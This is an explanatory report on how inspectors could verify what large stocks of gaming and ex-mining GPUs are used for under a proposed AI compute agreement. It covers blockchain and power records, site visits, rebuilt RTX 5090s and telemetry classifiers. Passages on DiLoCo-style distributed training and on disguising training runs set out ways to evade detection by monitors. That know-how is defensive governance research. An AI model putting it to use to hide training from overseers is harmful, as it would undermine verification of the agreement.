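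CoreWeave's total capacity at that time was 1,200 gigahashes per second, equivalent to about 12,600 RTX 3080s. Mining still brought in $9.7 million in 2022, 61% of the year's revenue, according to The Block's *CoreWeave previously mined Ethereum* (2025), which cites the company's filing for its stock market listing.

The company's later growth came from new hardware. CoreWeave's *Prospectus* reports that it invested $79 million in 2022, $3.1 billion in 2023 and $8.7 billion in 2024, and attributes the increases to its GPU fleet, networking equipment and software. At the launch price of $699, 12,600 RTX 3080s would have cost under $9 million, less than a thousandth of the total invested over those three years. Without a reliable count of the cards CoreWeave kept, this comparison is the best evidence that they contributed very little to its AI business.

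In a 2023 company post, *HIVE's Evolution Continues with GPU Cloud Venture*, Sharp wrote that the Canadian mining company HIVE was converting 38,000 Nvidia GPUs from mining to a cloud service. The post doesn't name the GPU models or explain what surrounding hardware HIVE replaced. A trial had so far produced revenue at a rate of just over $1 million a year, according to Blockworks' *Crypto miner Hive CEO anticipates $100M annual revenue from GPU computing*.

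HIVE's results suggest that its cloud business remained small. For the year to March 2026, HIVE (2026) reported revenue of $278.3 million from mining, which by then meant Bitcoin, and $19.5 million from high-performance computing. Some of the computing revenue probably came from newer chips, so the old cards probably earned less than this. A company that claims to rent out its old mining cards through a cloud business should be able to show how many of those cards customers are renting.

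Former mines are more valuable to AI companies for their buildings and power connections than for their old GPUs. Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Marble NC* (2026) describes a former mining site in North Carolina that now supplies 65 megawatts to CoreWeave's AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that the site holds the equivalent of 79,000 H100s and uses Nvidia's B200, a recent data center GPU. Matching that capacity would take about 660,000 RTX 3080s, which would draw about 210 megawatts before counting their host machines. Inspectors should therefore monitor large former mines even after the old cards are gone.

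### Whether the old cards still matter

The table compares a popular card from the earlier mining boom and one from the later boom with two newer cards.

| | On sale since | Memory | H100-equivalents in 10,000 cards | Could be left over from Ethereum mining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTX 1080 Ti | March 2017 | 11 GB | 230 | Yes |
| RTX 3080 | September 2020 | 10 GB | 1,200 | Yes |
| RTX 4090 | October 2022 | 24 GB | 3,340 | No |
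| RTX 5090 | January 2025 | 32 GB | 4,240 | No |

The GTX 1080 Ti has no tensor cores, which makes it nearly useless for training large models. The RTX 3080 has them, and 129 of these cards are enough to pass the memory threshold in the MIRI draft. Ten thousand RTX 3080s in suitable servers, running at 10% of their 16-bit peak, would take about 20 days to perform 10²³ operations, the draft's limit for further training of an existing model, and about six and a half months to reach 10²⁴, its limit for training a new one.

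In their original rigs, the same cards would be far slower. They also use nearly four times as much electricity as an H100 for the same peak speed, and cards used for mining are now at least four years old. A company that can buy newer chips has little reason to use them. But newer chips are scarce in 2026, and a limit on training could make old ones more attractive. Inspectors should still count RTX 3080s and similar cards in large stocks, but can give low priority to cards without tensor cores.

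### Testing the history of the cards

The easiest test is to check the model name. No RTX 4090 or 5090 can be left over from Ethereum mining, because Nvidia released both after the Merge, which ended Ethereum mining in September 2022. For older models, the inspector needs the date of manufacture, which the board maker can often look up from the serial number. Nvidia's partners kept making some RTX 30 cards after the Merge, and those also need another explanation. Some RTX 30 cards also had a limiter that slowed Ethereum mining, so a miner would have to explain why it chose them.

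The date of purchase also matters. A company that bought 5,000 used RTX 3080s in 2024 may truthfully say that they came from a mine, but they aren't left over from its own mining business. The inspector should ask why the company bought them after Ethereum mining had ended.

If the holder did mine, its income should appear on the blockchain. Most miners joined pools, which combined many miners' attempts and divided the coins according to the work each had done. The payments went to the miner's wallet, an account on the blockchain, where anyone can still see them. The holder can prove it controls a wallet by signing a message with the wallet's secret key. Pool records, where they survive, may also show the holder's hash rate over time.

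An inspector can use those payments to estimate how many cards were mining:

Hash rate = coins earned ÷ coins issued to all miners × network hash rate

HIVE's history illustrates this calculation. The company mined 7,675 ether, Ethereum's coin, in the second quarter of 2022, according to Blockworks. The network then issued about 13,000 ether a day, or nearly 1.2 million in the quarter, so HIVE's share was about 0.65%. On a network of 900 terahashes, that share implies a speed of 5.8 terahashes, or about 150 megahashes for each of 38,000 cards. This is well above the speed of an RTX 3080, which is about 95 megahashes.

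HIVE therefore almost certainly had other mining machines besides the 38,000 GPUs it later presented as a cloud fleet. Transaction fees could explain part of the difference, but hardly all of it. A company might sensibly keep its best cards and sell the rest, so this is not suspicious. But an inspector who knew only the 38,000 figure would have missed a large part of the old fleet, so inspectors should ask for the sales or disposal records.

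Electricity bills should match the same history. Miners ran their cards almost continuously, usually at reduced power to save money, which for an RTX 3080 meant around 230 watts. Ten thousand of these cards would have drawn around 2.3 megawatts until September 15, 2022. If the site's consumption didn't fall after that date, the holder should explain what the cards or their replacements were used for next.

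Some holders will say that they are still mining another coin. That claim is easier to check than most, because a coin's network pays only for completed calculations. The inspector can compare the hash rate recorded by the mining pool with what the declared cards should produce, and look for hours when it drops. But other machines could have done the work the pool recorded, so the inspector also needs to see the declared cards running.

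If the coins are worth less than the electricity used to mine them, the holder should also have a reason for mining. In October 2022, according to *The Power of Ethereum's Merge* (2022), no coin was profitable on GPUs at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. At 5 cents, only about 14% of mining activity was on profitable coins, even without counting the cost of the cards. Vera found that new hardware lost money on Ethereum Classic even with electricity below 3 cents.

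Those figures are four years old. Coin prices and competition change quickly, so an inspector has to repeat the calculation for the period in the declaration. Ten thousand RTX 3080s would use about 20 million kilowatt-hours a year, which costs $1 million at 5 cents per kilowatt-hour. Someone might accept a loss for a while because they expect a coin to rise or have electricity they can't sell. A company that has lost money this way since 2022 should have accounts that show the losses and who covered them.

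Wear is the weakest evidence that cards came from a mine. Years of mining leave dust, worn fans and dried-out thermal pads, so a batch of clean cards would cast doubt on the owner's claim. But four years of training models may leave a card looking much the same.

### What Nvidia's license proves

The license for the software that runs GeForce cards also makes an exception for mining. Around the start of 2018, Nvidia added a clause that barred data center use of the software, "except that blockchain processing in a datacenter is permitted" (The Register, 2018). Mining was therefore the one use that clearly complied for a company with a hall full of GeForce cards. Nvidia told the US news channel CNBC that it hadn't built the cards for data centers, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Nvidia updates GeForce EULA to prohibit data center use*, although many suspected that it wanted to sell more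 expensive chips.

The exception is missing from newer versions. NVIDIA's driver license of February 25, 2025 states only that GeForce software "is not licensed for datacenter deployment". The license that Debian, a version of Linux, distributes with an early 2024 driver has the same wording. An older NVIDIA license that includes the exception was still online in July 2026, so a holder could quote it in good faith. The inspector should check which driver is installed and which license came with it.

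Even the right license reveals little about what the cards do. The old exception permitted owners to mine but didn't require it, and nothing in either text prevents a card from training a model. A breach doesn't point to AI in particular either, because a company that streams games or renders films on GeForce cards in a data center would also breach the license. The 2025 license also forbids commercial hosting with the software unless Nvidia expressly allows it. *NVIDIA GeForce Datacenter Ban*, a post on a forum for AI developers, points out that Nvidia never defined a data center, so the owner of a small server room might not be in breach.

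The 2025 license may be more useful as a source of records. Users agree to give Nvidia information it reasonably requests to verify their compliance. Nvidia also collects details such as the GPU and processor models when users install the driver on Windows, though many mining rigs run Linux. The license gives inspectors no right to any of this information, but an agreement could require Nvidia to help check a declaration.

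### The mine in Fuzhou

The Fuzhou case shows that a mining company can present itself as another kind of computing business with the help of local officials. This Fuzhou is a city in Jiangxi province, not the better-known capital of Fujian. Xiao Yi, the city's Communist Party chief at the time, promoted what he called the digital economy.

In 2017 Xiao led a delegation to Germany and helped arrange a $1.69 billion deal with Genesis Mining and a local firm, Chuangshiji (Genesis) Technology. According to TechNode's *Corrupt Chinese official case offers clues on the country's crypto mining ban* (2021), the deal was for a "supercomputer computing service center", which turned out to be a large cryptocurrency mine. The Block (2021) identifies Lin Qingxing as the businessman who accompanied Xiao on the trip and was later arrested.

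Xiao presented the local firm as a model big data and cloud computing business, according to the South China Morning Post's account of a later program by China's state broadcaster, CCTV. He told the firm to "put up a performance" when other officials came to visit or inspect. From 2017 to 2020, the firm operated 160,000 mining machines. The crypto news site ChainCatcher reports that Xiao knew what the company really did and that some leading officials shared an interest in the mine.

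Shen also reported in the South China Morning Post that the mine used a tenth of the city's electricity. If each machine drew about a kilowatt, the machines together would have needed 160 megawatts. A cloud company of that size would have had many customers, and an inspector could have asked to speak to them. Claims that officials also falsified electricity statistics still need confirmation from the court record. Either way, inspectors would do better to get their figures from the grid operator than from a city government that supports the project.

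The party's anti-corruption commission announced its findings against Xiao in November 2021. In August 2023 a Hangzhou court sentenced him to life in prison for bribery and abuse of power. He had taken more than 125 million yuan (about $17 million) in bribes, according to Caixin's *Ex-Provincial Official Gets Life for Bribery and Aiding Crypto Mining* (2023). The court also found that his help for mining companies had caused serious losses of public property, according to The Block's *China sentences former party official to life in prison*.

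The details of the performance come from state television, which broadcast Xiao's confession, so they aren't independent evidence. But a commercial dispute supports the central fact that the business was a mine. TechNode reports that Genesis Mining and the local firm had been in legal disputes since 2018 over half a million items of mining equipment, worth perhaps $200 million. An inspector who searched court filings or asked the foreign supplier what it had delivered could have found evidence of mining about three years before the commission's announcement.

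## What a site visit can show

Records can show whether a company's account of its cards is plausible, but inspectors still have to check that the cards exist and see what surrounds them. A card's surroundings vary with its use much more than the card itself does, so inspectors will learn most from the host machines, the cables and the building.

Inspectors should count the cards first, then open some of the machines, trace the network connections, and look at storage, power and cooling. They should leave interviews until last, when they know enough to ask good questions.

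### Counting and identifying the cards

A criminal case from March 2026 suggests that inspectors need to do more than count boxes. In *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, announced charges against three people accused of sending AI servers to China through a company in Southeast Asia. Prosecutors allege that after the real servers had left for China, the defendants filled a warehouse with thousands of non-working replicas for the manufacturer's auditors. The defendants allegedly reused some of the replicas, with serial number labels moved onto them, for a US Commerce Department inspection. The allegations have not been proven in court.

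*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), by Scher and Thiergart of MIRI, recommends checking each chip's unique identifier as well as the count. To do this, inspectors have to switch on the machines and read the identifier that Nvidia's driver reports for each GPU, which doesn't depend on any label. They should start each machine from their own drive, because the owner's software could report false information. They should also run a short calculation to confirm that the card is as fast as its model name implies. If the company has several sites, inspectors should count the cards at all of them on the same day so that no card is counted twice.

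### Rebuilt RTX 5090s

Some of the RTX 5090s that inspectors find in China may no longer look like gaming cards. In October 2026 the Hong Kong outlet HKEPC posted a video of a Chinese factory that rebuilds them for servers. According to Lowyat.NET's *Leaked Video Shows How Chinese Factories Are Stripping RTX 5090 GPUs*, workers unbox the cards, remove the graphics chip and memory, solder them onto new boards, add a different cooler, then test and repack the rebuilt cards. The Russian site iXBT reports in *Вот куда уходят все (почти) GeForce RTX 5090* (2026) that hundreds of cards are visible, some in pieces and some under test. They include new cards from PNY, Gigabyte, Asus and Nvidia, and their memory apparently stays at 32 GB.

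The rebuild is meant to save space. Many retail RTX 5090s take up three or four slots, while the rebuilt card takes up two and blows its hot air out of the back, so more cards fit side by side in a server.

The video doesn't show how many cards China's factories rebuild in total. Tom's Hardware's *Leaked video exposes how industrial-scale Chinese factories are dismantling RTX 5090s* puts the number at "probably thousands" a day, without giving a source. Even 2,000 a day would be 730,000 a year, a large share of the million or so gaming and workstation cards that the Financial Times counted in 2026.

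In an earlier article, from 2025, Tom's Hardware described a workshop that tested every rebuilt card for 24 hours, which gives another way to check the estimate. If the factory in the video does the same, a few hundred cards on its benches would mean it finishes at most a few hundred a day, and a total in the thousands would take several such factories. The article says there are many, but doesn't name any. Playtech's *Mii de plăci video Nvidia RTX 5090, dezmembrate în fabrici din China* cautions that nobody has independently verified all the details of the footage, and that the cards' number, origin and destination are unknown.

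A rebuilt card proves that someone prepared it for a crowded server rack. That contradicts a claim that the card is meant for an internet café, but streaming companies, render farms and rental firms also use crowded racks. AI is the most likely use, given that new RTX 5090s now start at $8,500, but an inspector can't conclude that from the card alone. The new board adds no fast links and apparently no memory, so the card is no better at training than before.

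If the holder has no US notification or license for a GPU and its original board is gone, the identifier in the chip may be the only remaining link to its first sale, provided that Nvidia or its partners kept a record of that identifier.

### Opening a random sample

Inspectors can't open every machine at a large site, but they can calculate how many they need to open. Suppose a company has 10,000 RTX 5090s in 1,250 servers and says that all of them stream games. If a share *f* of the servers has been built for something else, the chance of finding at least one in a random sample of *n* servers is about:

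Chance of finding one = 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If 5% of the servers are different, inspectors who open 59 have a 95% chance of finding one. If only 1% are different, they need to open about 270 for the same chance. (The formula gives slightly more because it assumes inspectors could open the same server twice.) But five servers hold 40 cards, enough to exceed the speed threshold in the MIRI draft. Inspectors would have to open about 560 servers, nearly half the site, to have a 95% chance of finding one of those five.

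The inspectors should count the servers themselves and use random numbers to choose which ones to examine, without telling the company in advance. For each server, they record the processors, memory, drives and network adapters, and how each card connects to the host. If they find servers of a different type, they should sample those separately.

### Cables, storage, power and people

The inspectors follow the network cables from each open machine to the switch, the device that passes data between machines. They note the rated speed at both ends, since a slow port at either end limits the connection. They should also look for a second network alongside the ordinary one, and for fast adapters with nothing plugged into them.

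Storage capacity is not very informative, because the text used to train a language model doesn't take up much space. At four bytes per token, 1.4 trillion tokens fit into 5.6 terabytes, about as much as 56 large games. Saved copies of a model are a better clue. Training software normally writes one at regular intervals, and each full copy of the 8-billion-parameter model in earlier examples would be about 128 GB. But owners can delete or encrypt files, so finding no copies is only weak evidence that no model was trained there.

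Inspectors can compare the hardware that the building's power and cooling could support with the hardware the company has declared. Ten thousand RTX 5090s draw up to 5.75 megawatts, and their host machines and cooling need additional power. If the site has transformers and cooling for 20 megawatts, the company should explain whether it plans to expand or has machines elsewhere in the building. Scher and Thiergart also suggest comparing the power the declared chips should draw with the power the site uses, which requires meter readings.

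Inspectors should interview staff separately and ask about ordinary work. A technician can say who calls when a machine fails at night, which customers complain, and when the company last changed the network. The answers should agree with one another and with payroll and maintenance records. Inspectors should also ask who else uses the machines, because someone other than the cards' owner may be training models on them.

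*Puro-2B* (Luo, Cui et al., 2026) describes a project at Tsinghua University in Beijing that trained language models on RTX 5090s, some of them provided by an investment firm, Yanfu Investments. The best model has 2 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Its training took 17.6 days in all, on 24 cards at first and later on 96.

### The signs compared

The Tsinghua cluster is small, but its design is a useful guide to what a competent team needs to train on gaming cards. The table's training column draws on that design, with allowances for larger runs. The other columns list what each kind of work usually needs, so an honest site may differ from them.

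| Sign | Cloud gaming | Rendering | Science | Mining | Large-scale training | Value as evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processor and host memory per card | Several fast cores and 16 GB or more per player | Enough memory for the largest scene | Depends on the program | Very little, since one cheap processor runs the whole rig | A quarter of a server processor or more, with ample memory | Weak |
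| Width of each card's connection to its host | 8 or 16 lanes | 8 or 16 lanes | 8 or 16 lanes | 1 lane | 16 lanes | Strong |
| Network between machines (gigabits per second) | 10 to 25 | 10 to 25 | 1 to 400, depending on whether one simulation spans several machines | 1 or less | 200 to 400 or more | Strong |
| Storage | Games and players' saved progress | Scenes and finished frames | Simulation results or observations | Almost none | Training data and saved copies of the model | Easily changed |
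| Outside traffic | Heavy outgoing video, with an evening peak | Scenes coming in and frames going out | Occasional large transfers | Almost none | Little, unless several sites train together | Strong |
| Location | Close to players, often in many cities | Almost anywhere | University or research institute | Wherever power is cheap | Wherever there is plenty of power | Weak |
| Software | Games and video streaming tools | Rendering programs and a job queue | Simulation programs and a job queue | Mining program | AI training software and a job queue | Easily changed |
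| Staff | Game operations and customer support | Support for artists | Researchers and system administrators | A few technicians | AI and network engineers, often working remotely | Weak |

The three strong signs are useful for testing different claims. The width of a card's connection is the best test of a claim that the cards are used for mining. Single-lane connections fit that claim, and the owner can't widen them without new motherboards. If a company says its cards are mining but they sit in sixteen-lane servers, it has paid for equipment that miners don't need. The width helps very little in telling the other four uses apart.

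Network traffic in and out of the site is the best test of a claim that the GPUs are used to stream games, because the telecom company that installed the lines has its own record of their capacity and can usually say how much data they carried. The operator could change its software overnight, but ordering several hundred gigabits per second of new capacity would take much longer and leave records. Heavy traffic doesn't rule out AI training, though, because a company with plenty of real players could also be training models.

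The third strong sign, the network between machines, is the one that points most directly to training.

### Why a fast network is the best physical sign

Luo and colleagues used servers with two processors and eight cards each. They connected the servers by InfiniBand, a type of network common in supercomputers, so that the cards would not have to wait for one another's corrections after every step. Each server had a 400-gigabit-per-second connection. If the same server streamed games to eight players at 20 megabits per second each, it would use 160 megabits per second, or 1/2,500 of that capacity. Loading games from central storage takes more, but 10 or 25 gigabits per second is plenty.

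Even with this network, the cards spent some time waiting. Each card performed 238 trillion useful operations per second when Luo and colleagues used 24 cards, but only 192 trillion with 96, partly because combining the corrections took up more of each step. Both speeds are still very good for gaming cards. They are close to or above the card's 16-bit peak because most of the arithmetic used 8-bit numbers. At the lower speed, 96 cards would need about two months to perform 10²³ operations, the lower of the MIRI draft's two training limits. The result may not carry over to much larger models, which would have to be spread over more cards.

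A network like this is also expensive and hard to overlook. A site with 1,250 such servers would have thousands of thick cables and rows of switches, and the company would have invoices for them. Some scientific simulations also need a fast network, such as those that create the grids for lattice physics, and a company might have bought a used network cheaply. But if a company says its cards stream games or render separate frames, inspectors should ask for the design documents and find out who asked for the network.

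### Training over slow links

The absence of a fast network used to be good evidence that a site wasn't training large models. It is weaker evidence now, because developers have found ways to train with much less communication between GPUs.

DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, is one of the best-known methods for reducing the data that chips exchange during training. It divides the chips into groups, each with its own copy of the model. Each group trains its copy for many steps on its own share of the data. The groups then average the changes to their copies and continue training. If they do this every 100 steps instead of after each one, they exchange about a hundredth as much data.

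The 10,000 RTX 4090s in the earlier example were idle 99% of the time on a 10-gigabit network. If they exchanged corrections only every 100 steps, they would compute for about 12 seconds between 13-second waits and be busy nearly half the time. They would still be less than half as good as a well-connected cluster, because the copies of the model drift apart between exchanges and averaging them loses some of what each has learned. This loss grows with the number of copies.

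*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), from a team at Google, describes a newer version that also lets the groups run at different speeds. A central program collects updates from the groups that are ready and doesn't wait for the rest. The team simulated failures among 2.4 million chips, each of which broke down once a year on average. The system did useful work 40% of the time with the chips in one group and 86% of the time with 16 groups. The real experiments used only thousands of chips. A run of this kind can continue while one of its sites is switched off for an inspectors' visit.

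In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) warned that these methods would make training harder to detect. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), they found that startups had already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents. By 2026 the largest such model, Covenant-72B, had about 73 billion parameters. Training it took 4.8 × 10²³ operations, nearly half the MIRI draft's limit for a new model. An inspector who finds several hundred cards on an ordinary network therefore can't clear the site without knowing what data it exchanges with other places.

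### MIRI's simulation and the memory limit

MIRI's draft counts chips that work together over a network as one cluster, but such a cluster is hard to find if each site is too small to register. MIRI described a simulation of this problem in April 2026, and the full report, Rahman's *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026), appeared on May 28. He assumed that every site stays below the draft's speed threshold and has an ordinary internet connection of 100 megabits per second, and that training can last about two years.

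Under those assumptions, 10²⁴ operations would take two sites and $1.6 million of hardware, 10²⁵ would take 34 sites and $31 million, and 10²⁶ would take about 4,700 sites and $3.8 billion. The larger results are uncertain because Rahman based his efficiency estimates on experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies of the model, then extrapolated them to hundreds or thousands of sites. He also modeled only data center chips, so the numbers don't apply directly to gaming cards.

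These results are why MIRI added its limit on memory. The old definition counted only speed, so a site could stay under its threshold by using slower chips with a lot of memory. In the simplest form of this training, each site has to hold a whole copy of the model, so a limit on memory also limits the model's size. In Rahman's examples, it lowers the maximum from about 240 billion parameters to 91 billion. A developer with a lot of computing power then has to either train a model too small to make good use of it or divide each copy among several sites that must exchange data constantly.

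Rahman estimates that the limit would force a developer to use about five times as many sites for a model of the same quality. The cost would nearly double according to the April article, but rise by roughly 50% for 10²⁵ operations according to the full report. The report does not settle whether the limit covers gaming cards, although Rahman expects it not to affect render farms that use GDDR memory.

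MIRI relies on more than the limit. In April it answered that a secret network would need tens of thousands of nodes, with technicians to install and maintain each one, and that some of the technicians would talk. MIRI also expected governments to have located most chips at the start of the agreement, leaving few to hide. A party that suspects something could then demand a challenge inspection at short notice, which might find evidence at one site that leads to the others. In the full report, Rahman adds that governments could trace the purchases, much as banks look for customers who split up payments to avoid attention.

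This is convincing for the largest runs, but less so for smaller ones, given the full report's numbers. Two sites are enough for 10²⁴ operations, the draft's limit for a new model, and a handful of loyal employees could run them. The memory limit doesn't help, because the two sites in that example don't exceed it. Even if the 34 sites for 10²⁵ operations became 170, that would be far fewer than tens of thousands. Rahman rates whistleblower programs as highly effective against companies but not against states, which can punish employees who talk. He rates challenge inspections as moderately effective against both, and recommends visiting all suspected sites at the same time, since a run could survive the loss of one.

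### What happens before and after the visit

A single announced visit can't establish what the cards were doing the day before. The owner has had time to replace the software and files, and perhaps to rehearse the staff. Officials who visited the mine in Fuzhou saw a "performance" of a cloud computing business. Equipment that takes weeks to install is harder to stage, so inspectors can be more confident about what the site can do than about what it has done.

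Inspectors learn just as little from a visit about how the GPUs will be used the next day. A render farm that already has a fast network can start training without rewiring. The Tsinghua model took 17.6 days to train, so the whole run could fit between two monthly inspections. Twelve unannounced visits a year on random dates would have only about a 45% chance of catching a run that long. For comparison, the New START treaty allowed the United States and Russia 18 inspections each per year, spread over all of the other's nuclear sites. Those inspections stopped in 2020.

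Inspectors can use the first visit to make later ones more useful. They can photograph the network, record the identifiers of switches as well as cards, and put numbered seals on unused ports. The owner would have to explain a broken seal, though it wouldn't prove that anyone had trained a model. The draft by Scher and colleagues would give inspectors ongoing physical access to the chips until better monitoring technology exists. That is practical at a few hundred large data centers, but much harder at thousands of small sites with gaming cards.

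## What measurements of running cards can show

A site visit shows inspectors what a stock of cards could do, but they need readings from running cards to learn what the cards are being used for and to keep checking after the visit. AI training, games, mining and rendering each load a card differently, which affects its power draw and the counters that Nvidia builds into its chips. In 2026, researchers used such readings to identify AI training with about 98% accuracy, but none reported testing video games, the use that many holders of GeForce cards will declare.

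### What a card's readings reveal

Nvidia's driver reports a card's power draw, temperature, memory in use, clock speeds and how much data is passing through its slot. It also reports utilization, which here means the share of time the card was running any program. A mining card and a training card can both show 100%, so an inspector can learn little from this figure alone.

More detailed counters record how much of the time the matrix units (tensor cores) and the memory were active. Nvidia's data center software can read them during normal work, but mainly on data center GPUs. On other cards, the usual alternative is a tool programmers use to find out why their code is slow. Monitoring with this tool would make any game unplayable, because programs take 13 to 54 times as long, according to *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026).

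GeForce cards have a circuit for compressing video, which the A100 and H100 lack. The driver reports how busy this circuit is, and a game-streaming service normally needs it the whole time someone is playing.

The table lists the patterns expected from how each kind of program works. Real programs vary, so inspectors should measure some at the site before relying on the table.

| Work | Power draw over time | Matrix units | Memory traffic | Video encoder | Traffic between machines |
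|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Repeats with every step | Busy for most of each step | High, especially when parameters change | Idle | Large regular bursts |
| Inference | Follows users' requests | Busiest while reading prompts | Highest while writing answers | Idle, except in video services | Little, if the model fits in one machine |
| Cloud gaming | Irregular, changing with the scene | Short bursts in some games | Irregular | Busy | Little |
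| Mining (Ethereum type) | Flat for hours | Idle | Close to the maximum | Idle | Almost none |
| Rendering | High during a frame, lower between frames | Short bursts to clean up images | Depends on the scene | Usually idle | Scene files and finished frames |
| Science | Often repeats with every time step | Depends on the program | Often high | Idle | From none to heavy |

Training stands out because the card repeats the same step thousands of times. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) report in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* that the easiest part of the step to recognize is the update of the model's parameters. During the update, the card mostly moves numbers in and out of memory, so its arithmetic circuits do little work and its power draw briefly falls. For some of the larger models they tested, a full step took a little over a second.

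A game often draws 60 frames a second, and the work in each frame depends on what the player sees. One reading a second averages those frames together, so it shows only slower changes, such as a loading screen or a player leaving. A mining card repeats the same calculation all day. A rendering card works hard until it finishes a frame, then pauses to save it and load the next scene.

Training also sends far more data between machines than game streaming does, although a method such as DiLoCo narrows the gap.

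### Where the patterns overlap

An inspector can't treat active matrix units as a sign of training, because some games use them to sharpen images and many rendering jobs use them for AI denoising. The games typically need them for a millisecond or two per frame, which at 60 frames a second is at most about an eighth of the time. Training keeps the units busy for much longer, but an inspector needs the detailed counters to see the difference.

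Scientific simulations can also resemble training in their pattern of power use. Molecular dynamics programs, like training, repeat the same step many times, so their power draw may rise and fall at regular intervals.

Inference is the hardest to separate from training, because reading a long prompt uses the same calculations as the first part of a training step. Rahman and Tajdari tried 286 non-training setups on an H100. In 101 of them, the ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic was within the range they had measured for training. An inspector therefore has to look at how the readings change over time.

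A busy video encoder is good evidence that a card is producing video, but it doesn't rule out other work, since PilotFish trained models in the gaps between a game's frames.

### Grouping jobs by the resources they use

Much of the research on GPU workloads comes from computing centers that want to save power or waste fewer chips and have little reason to ask what a job is for. *Minos* (Jain, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured 18 workloads, including language models, image generators and physics simulations. It recorded power every one or two milliseconds on AMD's MI300X, a data center GPU, and measured the use of memory and arithmetic circuits on Nvidia A100s.

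Jain and colleagues grouped the workloads by how often and how far the chip exceeded its rated power. One group contained a language model answering questions, an image generator and LAMMPS, a program that simulates atoms. All three use the arithmetic circuits heavily. A lattice physics program changed groups when it ran on a larger grid. The average errors they report, 4% for predicting a job's power draw and 3% for predicting its speed, do not measure how well the method would recognize a job's purpose.

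In *Characterizing Production GPU Workloads using System-wide Telemetry Data* (2025), Cankur, Kulkarni and colleagues studied 75,703 real jobs from one month on Perlmutter, a US supercomputer with A100s. The system recorded the detailed counters every 10 seconds. They classified 81% of the jobs as limited mainly by memory speed and the rest as limited by arithmetic. This classification also describes how a job uses resources without identifying its purpose.

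In their results, however, about 18% of the jobs used matrix units together with double-precision arithmetic, which AI rarely needs, so many of these jobs were probably scientific. An inspector who treated every use of matrix units as a sign of AI would have suspected thousands of such jobs.

Cankur and colleagues also found that 12% of the jobs with four GPUs never used three of them, because Perlmutter assigns whole machines. Adding up card-hours from a laboratory's job log can therefore overstate how many cards the laboratory needs. The counter readings would correct that mistake if nobody had falsified them, but neither team tested its method against deliberate deception.

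### Recognizing training from the driver's readings

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) treated it as an open question whether anyone could reliably classify computing work as training, inference or unrelated to AI. Researchers had already sorted AI jobs from ten model architectures with 95% accuracy, according to *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), but such tests usually assumed honest users.

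Rahman and Tajdari ran about 150 programs a total of 1,404 times on nine Nvidia GPU models and took nine readings from the driver every second. The programs included AI training and inference, cryptocurrency mining, scientific simulations, video processing and rendering in Blender. Three of the GPUs were GeForce models: the RTX 5090, the RTX 5080 and a laptop version of the RTX 4050.

They used the readings to train a random forest, a program that combines the votes of hundreds of simple decision trees. It classified each 30-second period by whether the card was training a model, and was right 98.2% of the time. It correctly identified 98.9% of the training periods and mislabeled 3.1% of the other periods as training.

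That error rate is low for an experiment but high for continuous monitoring. A day has 2,880 half-minute periods, so a card that never trained a model could still produce about 88 false alarms. The errors probably cluster in a few programs, so some honest owners would get far more false alarms than others. Inspectors would need to see repeated alarms before acting.

The results for GeForce cards were nearly as good. When the classifier was trained on some programs and tested on others running on the same GPU model, its accuracy was 99.9% for the RTX 5080, 97.6% for the RTX 5090 and 95.1% for the laptop card. It made no errors on any of the three when trained only on the other eight GPU models. This result may overstate the method's accuracy, because the training data probably included many of the same programs running on those other GPUs. Classifiers trained on a single GeForce model were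 often right less than half the time on data center GPUs, so inspectors should collect examples from many GPU models.

Rahman and Tajdari then spent five rounds disguising training as other work, and retrained the classifier after each round. The original version, trained only on undisguised examples, missed nearly all of some disguised runs. After retraining, the classifier caught an average of 95% of the training hidden by methods that were new to it. It did worse against disguises designed by someone who knew how it worked, catching only 43% of the hardest of these.

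Training spread over several GPUs was easier to detect, with a detection rate of at least 99.6%. This is encouraging because large models need many cards. But the largest GeForce test used two RTX 5090s, and no test used more than one host machine, so an inspector shouldn't assume the same accuracy for a thousand gaming cards on an ordinary network.

### Reading the power cable

The driver runs on the owner's machine, so an owner who controls the software could report false readings. Gargiulo and Kulp avoided the driver by clamping a sensor around the power cable of an H200. The sensor detects the magnetic field of the current, and inspectors could own and read it themselves.

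The researchers recorded 930 five-second samples from 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads. Their classifier sorted these into training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, even for models it hadn't seen. The non-AI workloads were mostly small test programs for tasks such as sorting numbers or copying memory. A real game or film scene changes much more from moment to moment, so the 97% may not apply to a streaming service or a render farm.

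Gargiulo and Kulp also recorded 680 samples of training disguised by four methods. When trained on three of the methods, the classifier caught at least 99% of the samples from the fourth in all but one case. In that case, it caught between 48% and 88%, and adding a check for the power drop during the update raised this to at least 98%. In the cases they measured, the disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%, so an owner who hid a run this way would need more cards or more time.

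The H200 in this test was a plug-in card with its own power cable, like the RTX 5090, so inspectors could probably attach the same sensor to a gaming card. Neither this experiment nor the next one tested a GeForce card.

### Comparing a card with its declared work

Inspectors could also check whether a card is doing what its owner declared, without needing to know what training looks like. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested this on one H200. Kimpson recorded the current while the GPU was idle and while it ran a small language model, and used these recordings to define normal behavior. A monitor then compared new readings with the recordings every second and raised an alarm when three of five consecutive readings looked abnormal.

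The monitor caught all 188 periods of training that Kimpson had hidden among the declared work, usually within about three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours, but the GPU was in use for only half an hour of that time, so the result is weak evidence about false alarms on a busy card.

An alarm from this monitor means only that the work was undeclared. When Kimpson left one part of the language model's normal work out of the recordings, the monitor flagged all of that part. A streaming company with hundreds of games would have to record each one, and perhaps record it again after a major update. A render farm that accepts any customer's scenes could hardly declare them all in advance. The method suits a cryptocurrency mine better, because every card there runs one program for months.

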